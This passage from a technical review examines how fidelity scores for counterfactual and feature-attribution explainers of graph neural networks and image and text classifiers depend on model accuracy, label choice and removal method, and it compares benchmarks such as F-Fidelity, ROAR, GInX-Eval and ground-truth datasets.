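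They are right about averages but concede too much about a single input with two possible labels. The table of four cases shows that −1 always means a wrong model and a successful explainer, and that 0 always means a failed explainer, whether or not the model was right. Dropping the minus signs turns fidelity into validity. When researchers average the scores, however, successes on wrong predictions cancel successes on correct ones. Readers who have the average but not the individual scores need the model's accuracy and the validity to separate the two, and papers do not always report these.

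With three or more labels, even the individual scores become ambiguous. A counterfactual that moves the prediction from one wrong label to another scores $0 - 0 = 0$, the same as a failure.

### Setting the negative scores to zero

De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, present XPlore, an explainer that can add edges and change the features of vertices as well as delete edges. They define fidelity as the average of

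$$\max\left(1[\Phi(x) = y] - 1[\Phi(x') = y],\ 0\right)$$

so the −1 becomes 0. An explainer then neither gains nor loses on inputs that the model labels wrongly. The average is $a\,v_c$, and its highest possible value is $a$. This is better behaved than the GRETEL version, since success never costs a point. But an explainer that handles all of the model's mistakes still gets the same score as one that handles none of them, and the ceiling still depends on the classifier. Dividing by $a$ would remove the ceiling and leave $v_c$, the validity on correct predictions, which is easier to understand.

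The paper's results do not seem to follow this definition. On BZR, a set of 405 molecules, the model's accuracy is 0.9901 and every XPlore counterfactual is valid. The paper reports a fidelity of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.198, which matches the unclipped formula. The clipped formula would give 0.990 and 0.099. Several other entries have standard deviations above 0.5, which scores between 0 and 1 cannot produce. A few entries fit neither formula, such as XPlore's fidelity of 0.613 on a Twitter dataset where its validity is 0.507.

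The choice of formula matters for MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules. The reported accuracy of 88.30% corresponds to 166 correct predictions out of 188. (The paper calls it test accuracy, but it is not a possible result for a test set of a fifth of the molecules, so it appears to include the training data.) Solving the equations for XPlore and for RSGG-CE, the strongest competing explainer, gives whole numbers of molecules:

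| | XPlore | RSGG-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Changed, out of 166 correct predictions | 115 | 102 |
| Changed, out of 22 wrong predictions | 12 | 5 |
| Validity | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Fidelity as reported | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Fidelity with the clipped formula | 0.61 | 0.54 |

XPlore, the paper's own method, succeeded on 20 more molecules than RSGG-CE, but its lead in reported fidelity is only 6 because the 7 additional successes on wrong predictions count against it. The clipped score, which follows the paper's definition, gives it a lead of 13.

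De Sanctis and colleagues argue for using true labels because, when the model gets an input wrong, a counterfactual may merely move the prediction to the input's true class. This counts as a success under validity, although in their view it "is not a true solution". Their objection is reasonable if the reader wants to learn about the world. Suppose a model labels a tree "cycle", and removing one edge makes the model label it "no cycle". The graph had no cycle before and has none after, so we learn nothing from the pair about what makes a graph cyclic. The pair does help a developer find out what misled the model.

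The score detects such cases only when the model is wrong about the original. When the model is wrong about the counterfactual, the explainer receives the maximum score. This happens in the paper's own Tree-Cycles results, where the model has an accuracy of 100%. CF-GNNExplainer, a competing method that can only delete edges, changed the prediction for half of the 5,000 graphs. De Sanctis and colleagues note that it succeeded only on trees and that it cannot create cycles. So all these counterfactuals are graphs without cycles that the model labels "cycle". Each scores 1 because the original prediction was correct and the new one differs from it, so the method has a fidelity of 0.500, equal to its validity. To detect these false solutions, researchers would need the counterfactual's true label, which no version of this score uses.

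### More than two labels

With two labels, changing a wrong prediction always produces the true label. With more labels it may produce another wrong one, which costs the explainer nothing. Let $r$ be the share of wrongly labelled inputs whose counterfactual gets the original's true label. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = a\,v_c - (1-a)\,r$$

where $r$ is at most $v_w$. If every counterfactual is valid, fidelity lies between $2a-1$, when all counterfactuals of wrong predictions land on the true label, and $a$, when none do. An explainer that picked among the other labels at random would have $r = 1/(k-1)$ for $k$ labels. For two labels this is 1, which gives $2a-1$ again.

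XPlore's results on three datasets where all its counterfactuals are valid fall within this range:

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy $a$ | $2a-1$ | Reported fidelity | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 6 | 0.957 | 0.913 | 0.942 | 0.34 |
| Fingerprint | 15 | 0.750 | 0.499 | 0.730 | 0.08 |
| MSRC (images as graphs) | 20 | 0.423 | −0.155 | 0.423 | 0 |

On Fingerprint, $r$ is close to $1/14 = 0.07$, the value that choosing labels at random would give. On MSRC, XPlore's fidelity equals the model's accuracy, and RSGG-CE, whose counterfactuals are also all valid, has the same fidelity of 0.423. The match should not be exact, because XPlore's standard deviation of 0.57 requires some scores of −1, which should put its average slightly below the model's accuracy on these graphs. Both explainers changed every prediction, and their fidelity is low because the model was right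 on only 42% of the graphs, though a reader could easily take the score as evidence that the explainers are poor.

High accuracy does not guarantee a high score, either. On a set of 2,000 molecules tested against HIV, the model's accuracy is 99.8%, so an explainer that always succeeded would score at least 0.996. XPlore scores 0.323 and every other method scores less than 0.2. Validity is equally low, so the scores are low because the explainers mostly could not find changes that altered the prediction. Perhaps few of the edits they allow would alter it. A model that gave every molecule the same label would have no counterfactuals, however accurate it was.

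### Other scores with the same name

Some papers define fidelity without the true label. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's confidence in its original label falls, where higher is better. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.9 for the original molecule and 0.2 for the counterfactual, the fidelity is 0.7, whether or not the molecule is toxic. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic and colleagues, 2022) uses the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same after the change. This is 1 minus validity, so lower is better.

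Researchers originally used two other scores, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, to test a different type of explanation, which picks out the important part of a graph. Fidelity+ measures how much the prediction worsens when that part is removed, and Fidelity− measures how much it worsens when only that part remains. Researchers want a high Fidelity+ and a low Fidelity−.

Suppose an explainer changes every prediction of a two-label model, and the model's average confidence in its original labels falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The main definitions give these results for a model with 80% accuracy and for an equally confident model with 60% accuracy:

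| Definition of fidelity | 80% accuracy | 60% accuracy | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based, as in GRETEL | 0.60 | 0.20 | Higher |
| Label-based, with negatives set to 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Higher |
| Fall in confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | Higher |
| Share of predictions unchanged | 0 | 0 | Lower |

CF-GNNExplainer's fidelity scores in its original paper and in the XPlore paper are not directly comparable, because the best value is 0 in the first and close to 1 in the second.

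The fall in confidence depends on how confident the model is, not directly on its accuracy. If a model with five labels gives its chosen label a probability of 0.4, the fall can't exceed 0.4. Low accuracy therefore limits the score only when the model's confidence is correspondingly low. Villia and colleagues' model for Graph-SST5, a set of sentences with five levels of sentiment, has an accuracy of only 0.505, yet D4Explainer, which generates counterfactuals by gradual denoising, reaches a fidelity of 0.56 on it. Under either label-based definition, no explainer could score above 0.505 on this model.

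Villia and colleagues point out that this score depends on the size of the change and cannot show whether confidence fell because the edited graph is unlike anything in the training data. On one of their artificial datasets, D4Explainer makes an average of about 37 edits to graphs with about 25 edges and has a fidelity of 0.73. Some of the fall in confidence may come from how unusual the new graphs are rather than from removing what the model relied on.

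The choice of which inputs to average over can affect a score as much as the formula does. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) calculates fidelity as the average fall in confidence over only the inputs for which the explainer found a counterfactual. On a dataset with four artificial patterns, CF² has a fidelity of 0.95 and D4Explainer 0.89, but CF² found counterfactuals for only 61% of the graphs, while D4Explainer found them for all. If each failure counted as 0, as it does in the GRETEL formula, CF² would score 0.58 and D4Explainer would stay at 0.89.

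## Scoring feature attributions when the classifier is weak

An attribution ranks features but, unlike a counterfactual, doesn't include a changed input to run the model on, so removal tests create one from the ranking. A researcher removes the top-ranked features, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. Researchers usually remove features by replacing them, for example with black pixels or with a token that stands for a missing word. In a graph, they delete edges. If the top features mattered to the model, removing them should change the output a lot. In a second test, the researcher keeps only the top features, which should change the output very little.

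Researchers who work with text call the two results comprehensiveness and sufficiency, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They correspond to Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, the two graph scores mentioned earlier. The usual definitions come from the survey that also gave GRETEL its formula, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan and colleagues, 2020). Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's prediction for input $i$, $\hat{y}_i^{\text{rest}}$ its prediction after the top features are gone, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{top}}$ its prediction from the top features alone. Then

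$$\text{Fidelity}+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1[\hat{y}_i = y_i] - 1[\hat{y}_i^{\text{rest}} = y_i]\right)$$

$$\text{Fidelity}- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1[\hat{y}_i = y_i] - 1[\hat{y}_i^{\text{top}} = y_i]\right)$$

A second version of each score replaces $1[\cdot]$ with the probability the model assigns to $y_i$, so it also measures drops in confidence that are too small to change the prediction.

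### What $y_i$ stands for

The survey calls $y_i$ "the original prediction" of the graph, but it also describes Fidelity+ as a change in accuracy, which only makes sense if $y_i$ is the true label. If $y_i$ is the original prediction, the first term is always 1 and Fidelity+ is the share of predictions that change. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) separates the two readings, using the label-based score for explanations of the "phenomenon" and the prediction-based score for explanations of the model.

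They also put absolute value bars around each difference in the label-based score, as do *GInX-Eval* (2023) and PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for graph networks, in its *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. The bars can change the score considerably. Suppose a model labels 120 of 200 inputs correctly. After removal, 35 of these become wrong, and 25 of the other 80 become right. Without the bars, Fidelity+ is $(35-25)/200 = 0.05$. With them, it is $(35+25)/200 = 0.30$.

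With only two labels, the absolute-value bars turn the label-based score into the prediction-based one, just as dropping the minus signs turned counterfactual fidelity into validity. On a two-label problem, this library's "phenomenon" fidelity is therefore the share of predictions that change. With more labels the two scores differ, because only the prediction-based one counts a change from one wrong label to another. Below, "label-based" means the version without the bars.

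### The range that accuracy leaves

The average of $1[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$ over the test inputs is the model's accuracy $a$, and the average of the second term is its accuracy after removal. So

$$\text{label-based Fidelity}+ = a - a_{\text{rest}}$$

If the researcher removes every feature, the model gives every blank input the same label, and its accuracy falls to $b$, the share of inputs that actually have that label. An explainer that finds all the evidence the model uses can bring the accuracy down to about $b$, so the score has a usable range of about $a - b$. With two equally common classes, $b$ is 0.50, and the range is 0.45 for a model with 95% accuracy and 0.10 for a model with 60% accuracy.

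The score can exceed this value because removing features can also turn an input into evidence for the other class, which can push accuracy below $b$. If every prediction of a two-label model flipped, the score would be $2a-1$, as for counterfactuals. The stronger model would score 0.90 and the weaker one 0.20, so the stronger model's range is still four and a half times as wide.

Whether a model is weak in this sense depends on $b$ as well as $a$. The molecule classifier in the GRETEL experiments had an accuracy of 0.86, but 77% of the molecules belong to one class. If the model puts a blank molecule in that class, the range is about 0.09, which is smaller than for the balanced model with 60% accuracy. If it puts a blank molecule in the other class, the range is about 0.63. Running the model once on an empty input shows which class it chooses.

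Fidelity− has the same range, but a weak model makes explainers look good. An explainer that keeps only irrelevant features lowers accuracy to about $b$, so it scores a clearly bad 0.45 on the strong model but 0.10 on the weak one, close to the ideal of 0.

### How many test inputs a weak model needs

Each input adds 1, 0 or −1 to the sum behind label-based Fidelity+. If a share $c$ of the inputs add 1 or −1, and the score is $F$, then the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for $n$ inputs is

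$$\sqrt{\frac{c - F^2}{n}}$$

In the example above, $n$ is 200, $c$ is 0.30 and $F$ is 0.05, which gives 0.039. The weak model's entire range of 0.10 is about 2.5 times as large.

Comparing two explainers adds a second sampling error. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.055. A flawless explainer that scores 0.10 and a useless one that scores 0 would then be less than two standard errors apart, so a test on 200 inputs could not reliably tell them apart. On the strong model, the same two explainers would be 0.45 apart, or about eight standard errors.

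In practice researchers run both explainers on the same inputs, so the accuracy $a$ cancels out of the difference between their scores. The difference depends only on inputs where the model is right after one explainer's features are removed and wrong after the other's are. If this happens on 10% of inputs, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.022, and a difference of half the weak model's range becomes just detectable. But detecting the same fraction of each model's range still takes $(0.45/0.10)^2$, or about 20, times as many inputs for the weak model as for the strong one.

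The survey's experiments on sentences turned into graphs fit this pattern. Yuan and colleagues used the probability version of Fidelity+, with each explainer selecting 30% of the features. They compared the explainers with random selection, and SubgraphX, which searches for an important connected part of the graph, scored highest on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Model accuracy | Random explainer | SubgraphX | Difference |
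|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-SST2 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Graph-Twitter | 0.60–0.62 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SubgraphX's lead over random selection shrinks as the models get weaker. Accuracy may not be the only reason, because the datasets also differ in their sentences and labels. When a model divides its probability among five labels, the confidence in its prediction starts lower and can't fall as far.

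### When almost any removal changes the answer

The prediction-based score avoids the ceiling because it is measured against the model's own predictions, so it can range from 0 to 1 even if the model is no more accurate than chance. It has a different weakness, which depends on how close the model's decisions are.

For example, a lender's model might add up contributions from five features and offer a loan if the total reaches 60. One applicant's contributions are 50, 14, 12, 10 and 6, which total 92. Removing the largest lowers the total to 42 and changes the decision, while removing any other leaves it at 78 or more. An explainer scores 1 if removing the feature it picks changes the decision and 0 otherwise, so one that picks the top feature scores 1 and one that picks at random scores 0.2 on average. A second applicant's contributions are 20, 14, 12, 10 and 6, which total 62. Removing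 any one of them changes the decision, so the random explainer also scores 1.

A model that has learned little may make most of its decisions by such small margins, and we could then learn nothing about the explainer from a prediction-based Fidelity+ of 0.9. But an inaccurate model can also have wide margins, for example if it has memorized noise and is confidently wrong. Or it may give nearly every input the same label by a wide margin, so no removal changes the prediction and every explainer scores 0. We can detect the problem with small margins by scoring the random explainer, and a dominant label by checking the share of predictions in each class.

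Random selection can also score well when removing random edges is likely to break the pattern that determines a graph's label. In the survey's BA-2Motifs dataset, the label depends on whether the graph contains a five-node cycle or a small house shape. The random explainer had a Fidelity+ of 0.49, close to the 0.50 and 0.51 of two established methods, GNNExplainer and GNN-LRP. When 30% of a graph's edges are removed at random, all five edges of a cycle survive with a probability of about $0.7^5 = 0.17$, so the random explainer breaks the cycle about five times out of six. SubgraphX scored 0.86, so a better choice of edges could still raise the score.

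Another explainer, PGExplainer, had a Fidelity+ of only 0.11 on the same graphs, far below random selection. But its Fidelity− was 0.02, the best of all, so the edges it selected were almost enough on their own to preserve the model's output. A study that reported only Fidelity+ would have made PGExplainer look worse than chance.

The highest possible score also depends on how many features a model uses. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) remove features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and average the fall in the model's output over all the steps. One of their toy models adds four features with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. When all four features equal 1, both models output 1. With the correct ranking, the first model's output falls by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's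 output falls by an average of 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but the second gets a better score because its model relies mostly on one feature.

The same thing happens in real language models. On short Yelp reviews, the best score any ranking could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues rescale the score so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. This often changed which model seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but rarely changed the order of the explainers within one model. Comparing explanations of a weak model with those of a strong one requires this rescaling or something like it. The rescaling is slow because it requires a search over rankings, which took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

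### Inputs unlike the training data

An image with a tenth of its pixels blacked out looks like nothing the model saw in training. If the prediction changes, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may simply handle damaged images badly. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, measured the size of this effect by masking features at random. Their accuracy figures also give the score of a random explainer, because label-based Fidelity+ is the accuracy lost through removal. The last two columns are for a copy of the model after further training on randomly masked inputs:

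| Model and data | Accuracy with 0% and 10% masked | Random explainer's Fidelity+ | Copy's accuracy with 0% and 10% masked | Random explainer's Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, images (CIFAR-100) | 73.2%, 41.8% | 0.31 | 73.1%, 73.0% | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, same images | 50.3%, 39.9% | 0.10 | 46.9%, 47.3% | 0.00 |
| Convolutional network, boiler sensors | 82.2%, 57.9% | 0.24 | 86.4%, 63.9% | 0.23 |
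| LSTM, sentences (SST2) | 82.5%, 79.8% | 0.03 | 82.7%, 79.2% | 0.03 |

A random explainer that removes a tenth of the pixels scores 0.31 on the original ResNet, a standard image classifier. Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler scores for models like the sentence model, whose output barely changes when words are missing.

An earlier method, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deals with damaged inputs by removing the top-ranked features from the training data as well and training a new model on what is left. It needs a new model for every explainer, and the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If an explainer always cuts out a dog along its outline, the new model can still recognize the dog from the shape of the hole. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), also earlier, keeps the original model and removes only a random part of what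 the explainer selected, which leaves the input closer to normal.

F-Fidelity combines random removal with some retraining. It copies the model and trains the copy further on inputs with up to 10% of their features masked at random. It then removes a random half of the features that the explainer ranked highest, but never more than 10% of the whole input. The copy has already been trained on inputs with this much missing. F-Fidelity repeats the removal 50 times for each input and averages the results. The training masks don't depend on any explainer, so they give no information about the class, and one copy can be used for all the explainers in a study.

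To test the method, Zheng and colleagues needed explainers whose correct order they knew. They took the attributions from one explainer and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them with noise. A good score should fall steadily as the noise increases, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −1 between noise and Fidelity+. These are the results for the ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Explainer | Ordinary Fidelity+ | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
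|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

For GradCAM and LayerCAM, ordinary Fidelity+ mostly ranked the noisier versions higher. This is probably because these explainers highlight compact regions, while noise scatters the removed pixels over the image, which does more damage to a model that has never seen such images. F-Fidelity is the only one of the four methods with the right sign in every row, but −0.26 is a weak result. In this test, the problem appeared only with Fidelity+, and all four methods ordered the versions correctly with Fidelity−. The test also only compares an explainer with noisier versions of itself, which is easier than comparing two different explainers.

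F-Fidelity worked perfectly on the vision transformer, even though that model is right only half the time. CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, so guessing gives 1% accuracy and the usable range is still almost 0.5. The boiler network shows a limit of the method. Further training raised its accuracy on complete inputs, but random masking still lowered that accuracy by 22.5 percentage points.

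F-Fidelity has two drawbacks that matter more for weak models. Its score measures the copy rather than the model being explained, and the two agree less when the copy was trained with more masking. It also uses true labels, so the ceiling of about $a - b$ remains. Zheng and colleagues note that scores become negative on inputs the model gets wrong, and in one such case GradCAM scored −0.006. Replacing the true label with the copy's own prediction for the complete input would remove the ceiling and keep the protection against damaged inputs.

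### What agreement says about a surrogate

Surrogates need no removal test, because a researcher can compare their predictions directly with the model's. The share of inputs on which the two agree, $f$, is a prediction-based score. People often use a surrogate with high agreement to draw conclusions about the world, and then the surrogate's own accuracy matters.

With two labels, a surrogate is right in two situations: it agrees with the model and the model is right, or it disagrees and the model is wrong. Let $w$ be the share of inputs in the second situation. The surrogate disagrees on a share $1-f$ of all inputs, so it disagrees with a correct model on $1-f-w$. It therefore agrees with a correct model on $a-(1-f-w)$, and its own accuracy is

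$$s = a-(1-f-w) + w = a + f - 1 + 2w$$

The share $w$ can't be larger than $1-f$, the share of disagreements, or $1-a$, the share of the model's mistakes. It also can't be less than 0 or less than $1-f-a$, since the model has to be wrong on any disagreements beyond its $a$ correct predictions. Putting these limits into the equation gives

$$|a+f-1| \;\le\; s \;\le\; 1-|a-f|$$

If a model has 70% accuracy and a surrogate agrees with it on 95% of inputs, the surrogate's accuracy lies between 65% and 75%. If the surrogate disagrees with the model's correct and wrong predictions at the same rate, its accuracy is $0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 = 0.68$. Readers who are told only "95% fidelity" can't tell that the surrogate is wrong in roughly a third of cases. At the upper limit, the surrogate is more accurate than the model, as in the earlier example with 90% agreement. This helps with prediction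 but not with debugging, because the surrogate misdescribes the model on some of the mistakes a developer wants to understand.

Agreement is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A weak model trained on unbalanced data may give 95% of inputs the same label, and a surrogate that always outputs this label would agree with the model on 95% of inputs without using any feature.

Agreement can also hide a reliance on the wrong features, as in Rudin's re-arrest example. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models as sums of separate terms so they could calculate each feature's true contribution. They ranked up to five explainers twice, first by how well their attributions added up to the model's output and then by how close the attributions were to the true contributions. The correlation between the two rankings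 ranged from 0.2 to 1 over seven combinations of model and dataset, so matching the output was a good sign of a correct explanation in some cases but a very weak one in others.

### Choosing a score for a weak model

A developer who wants to know what a weak model does should use prediction-based Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, and compare both with a random explainer. The random explainer must remove the same number of features from the same inputs and replace them in the same way. The difference for each input is more useful than the average score alone. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) follows this approach. It draws 30 sales series at random from 174,685, measures how much faster the forecast changes when features are removed in order of attribution than in random order, and tests whether the average difference is above zero. The difference was clearly above zero,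 but the sample was small, and the study warns against concluding that the method explains every series equally well.

Researchers should score explanations of correct and wrong predictions separately. Amara and colleagues found that most explainers did worse on a model's wrong predictions, except for a simple gradient method called Saliency. Mixing the two groups therefore favors Saliency more as the model gets worse. Some of the drop may come from their label-based measures, which ignore changes from one wrong label to another. There is little other evidence on weak models. Amara and colleagues list eleven papers that introduce graph explainers. Seven report the model's accuracy, and only one of those seven used models below 80%.

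The choice of replacement can also create false differences, since *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explainers depends heavily on what replaces the removed features, such as noise or a plausible filling. A ranking that holds for only one kind of replacement is weak evidence about the explainers. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) found that models typically give unreliable probabilities for altered inputs, which is a further problem for scores based on confidence. It proposes a correction, ReCalX, for the particular alterations that an explainer uses. Before choosing a score, a researcher can mask 5% and 10% of the features at random, as Zheng and colleagues did. If many predictions change, ordinary removal tests are unreliable and the researcher needs a fine-tuned copy of the model.

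*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, which avoids altered inputs completely. It measures how well an explanation's top features predict the model's output across the real dataset. This suits a weak model because AXE doesn't use true labels. But in the earlier example of a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores the correlated $x_2$, AXE would give an explainer credit for naming $x_2$. AXE also needs a baseline of randomly chosen features, because even irrelevant features score well when the model nearly always gives the same label.

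Testing whether the scores depend on what the model learned in training requires an untrained copy as a control, which none of these baselines provides. A scientist who wants to know which features carry information about the true label has to use the label-based score. She should report $a$ and $b$ for the same inputs she explains. If the difference is only 0.10, a better model will usually help her more than a better explainer.

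## Comparing an explanation with features known to matter

Researchers can avoid removal tests by building a dataset whose correct explanations they know in advance. They choose the features that determine the label, plant them in otherwise random inputs, train a model, and check whether the explainer ranks the planted features highest. In the BA-2Motifs graphs, for example, the expected explanation is the edges of either a five-node cycle or a house-shaped motif.

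Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, measure the match with the Jaccard index. If $P$ is the set of edges that the explainer picks and $G$ the set of planted edges, the score is

$$J = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

A house has six edges, four for the square and two for the roof. An explainer that returns five of them and one wrong edge scores $5/7 = 0.71$. Planted edges make up about 22% of a BA-2Motifs graph, so an explainer that picks six edges at random scores about 0.12.

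In Oh and Jin's chain $f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g$, this score compares the explanation $g$ directly with the world $f$ and leaves out the model $h$. It is a fair test of the explainer only if the model uses the planted features. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for graph explanations, warns that it is not always clear whether the model does.

### A smaller shape that predicts the label

In the BA-Shapes dataset, researchers attach house-shaped subgraphs to a random graph and train a model to recognize the nodes that belong to a house. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) compares the house with smaller shapes using entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about the label. A square or a triangle predicts the label about as well as the whole house, so training does little to make a model detect all six of the house's edges when three or four are enough.

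Suppose a model has to tell graphs containing a house from graphs containing a five-node cycle, and the rest of each graph is a random tree, which has no cycles. Only the house contains a triangle, formed by its roof and the top of its square. A model that outputs "house" if it finds a triangle and "cycle" otherwise is therefore always right. A correct explainer returns the three triangle edges for a house graph. It returns no edges for a cycle graph, because removing any edge leaves the output unchanged.

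| Graph | Edges the model relies on | Planted edges | Score of a correct explainer | Score of a program that finds the planted shape without querying the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cycle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

With equal numbers of both graphs, the correct explainer averages 0.25 and the program that ignores the model averages 1. The model's accuracy is 100%, so a reader who checks only the accuracy would blame the explainer for its low score.

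The study's remedy is to search the graphs for predictive shapes before deciding which answers count as right. This search can add the triangle to the acceptable answers, but it cannot show whether a particular model uses the triangle, the square or the whole house.

### The pitfalls that Faber and colleagues describe

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) make this objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. According to Amara and colleagues, the paper describes five pitfalls in the widely used synthetic datasets and offers three new benchmarks meant to reduce them. Agarwal and colleagues discuss three of the pitfalls: redundant evidence, weak models and trivial explanations.

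Evidence is redundant when any one of several patterns is enough to identify the label, as with the triangle and the square. In Agarwal and colleagues' set of molecules, a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group is a valid explanation of why a molecule causes mutations. They score the explainer's answer against every valid explanation and keep the best score. This works only if the researchers have listed every pattern the model might use, and few people would think to list "no triangle" as an explanation for a cycle.

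A weak model may predict from something other than the planted features, even if only one pattern determines the label. A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a model with two equally common labels recognizes the planted pattern in a share $p$ of inputs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{2} \quad\text{so}\quad p = 2a - 1$$

A model with 95% accuracy then uses the pattern on 90% of inputs, and a model with 60% accuracy uses it on only 20%. Discarding the wrong predictions doesn't help much, because the weaker model uses the pattern for only a third ($0.20/0.60$) of its correct predictions and gets the rest by lucky guesses. Real models don't divide so neatly into recognition and guessing, and even a perfectly accurate model may not use the whole pattern, as the triangle model shows.

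An explanation is trivial if a method that knows nothing about the model can find it. Agarwal and colleagues mention one such method, picking nodes or edges at random. In BA-Shapes, picking the edges closest to the node being explained would probably also recover much of the house. Researchers can detect trivial explanations by scoring these simple methods alongside the explainers.

Agarwal and colleagues say their dataset generator, ShapeGGen, avoids all three pitfalls. A generator can make the planted pattern unique and hard to find by chance, but it can't prevent weak models, because what a model learns also depends on its design and training.

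They also use a score similar to Fidelity−, which measures how much the model's output changes when only the top 25% of an input's features are kept. It runs from 0 for no change to nearly 1 for a very large change. Across eight explainers, the average score was 0.75 for models trained on planted houses and about 0.30 for models trained on planted triangles. From this they conclude that explainers fail on large patterns. Part of the difference may come from the cutoff, since a quarter of the features may be enough to include a triangle but not a house.

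### Retraining without the planted edges

*GInX-Eval* can test whether planted edges inform a model. It works like ROAR, except that it trains the existing model further instead of training a new one. It measures test accuracy as the share of removed edges grows. Researchers remove edges in one of three orders: planted first ("Truth"), planted last ("Inverse") or random.

On BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either houses or grids, accuracy fell sharply after 10% of edges were removed in the Truth order. It began to fall only after 20% in random order, and didn't fall in the Inverse order. Without the further training, accuracy fell even in the Inverse order, because the model hadn't been trained on graphs with so many missing edges.

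The study reports the same contrast between Truth and Inverse on all five datasets with known answers and concludes that the planted edges contain crucial information. However, random removal hurt accuracy about as much as the Truth order did on every dataset except Benzene, a set of molecules. According to the study, this is because a random selection includes some planted edges, and losing a few can be enough to break the pattern. It adds that other edges may be correlated with the planted ones. So the planted edges are informative, but on most of these datasets the test doesn't show that they are much more informative than other edges.

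On MNISTbin, a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, removing most of the edges lowered accuracy by at most a few hundredths. The study suggests that the model relies more on the features of nodes and edges than on the structure of the graph. An explainer that misses the "correct" edges on this dataset may therefore miss very little that the model relies on.

Random removal took out more informative edges than the established explainers GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer did. This contradicts Agarwal and colleagues' results, in which gradient-based methods came second only to SubgraphX.

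The main weakness of the test is that further training can change what the model uses. If we remove the whole house or cycle from each graph in the triangle example, no model can do better than guessing, so the test shows that the house is informative even though the original model used only the triangle. If we remove just the triangle, the houses no longer contain any cycles, and the model can learn to output "cycle" when it finds a cycle and "house" otherwise. Accuracy returns to 100%, so the triangle seems unimportant although the original model relied on it completely. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges a related problem, in which accuracy holds steady until every correlated edge is removed. The test also takes a lot of computation, since the model needs further training for each explainer at each level of removal, and *GInX-Eval* recommends it for validating benchmarks and other scores instead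 of for routine use.

### Replacing the trained model with an ideal one

Another remedy is to explain a model that uses the known features by construction. Prado-Romero and colleagues did this for counterfactuals with their program that searches a graph for a cycle. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) did it for images with ShapBPT, an explainer that divides an image into regions following its colors and outlines and estimates each region's Shapley value. The usual SHAP method for images uses rectangles instead.

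Their ideal model uses a hand-drawn mask $G$ that marks the object's pixels. If $S$ is the set of pixels left visible, its output is

$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

If the object has 1,000 pixels and 250 are visible, the model outputs 0.25. Each object pixel contributes 1/1,000 and each background pixel contributes 0, so any error in the attribution comes from the explainer. Rashid and colleagues ran the experiment for this reason, because a trained model may recognize an object from "partial details or using weak correlations". On this model, ShapBPT beat the rectangular version whenever both had the same number of model queries (100, 500 or 1,000).

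They admit that the ideal model is less realistic than a trained one. Its output is a plain sum, so each part of the object matters the same amount whether or not other parts are visible, and gray patches don't distort the output. It also gives every pixel inside the outline the same weight, which suits an explainer that follows outlines. A trained model, by contrast, might recognize a dog almost entirely from its head.

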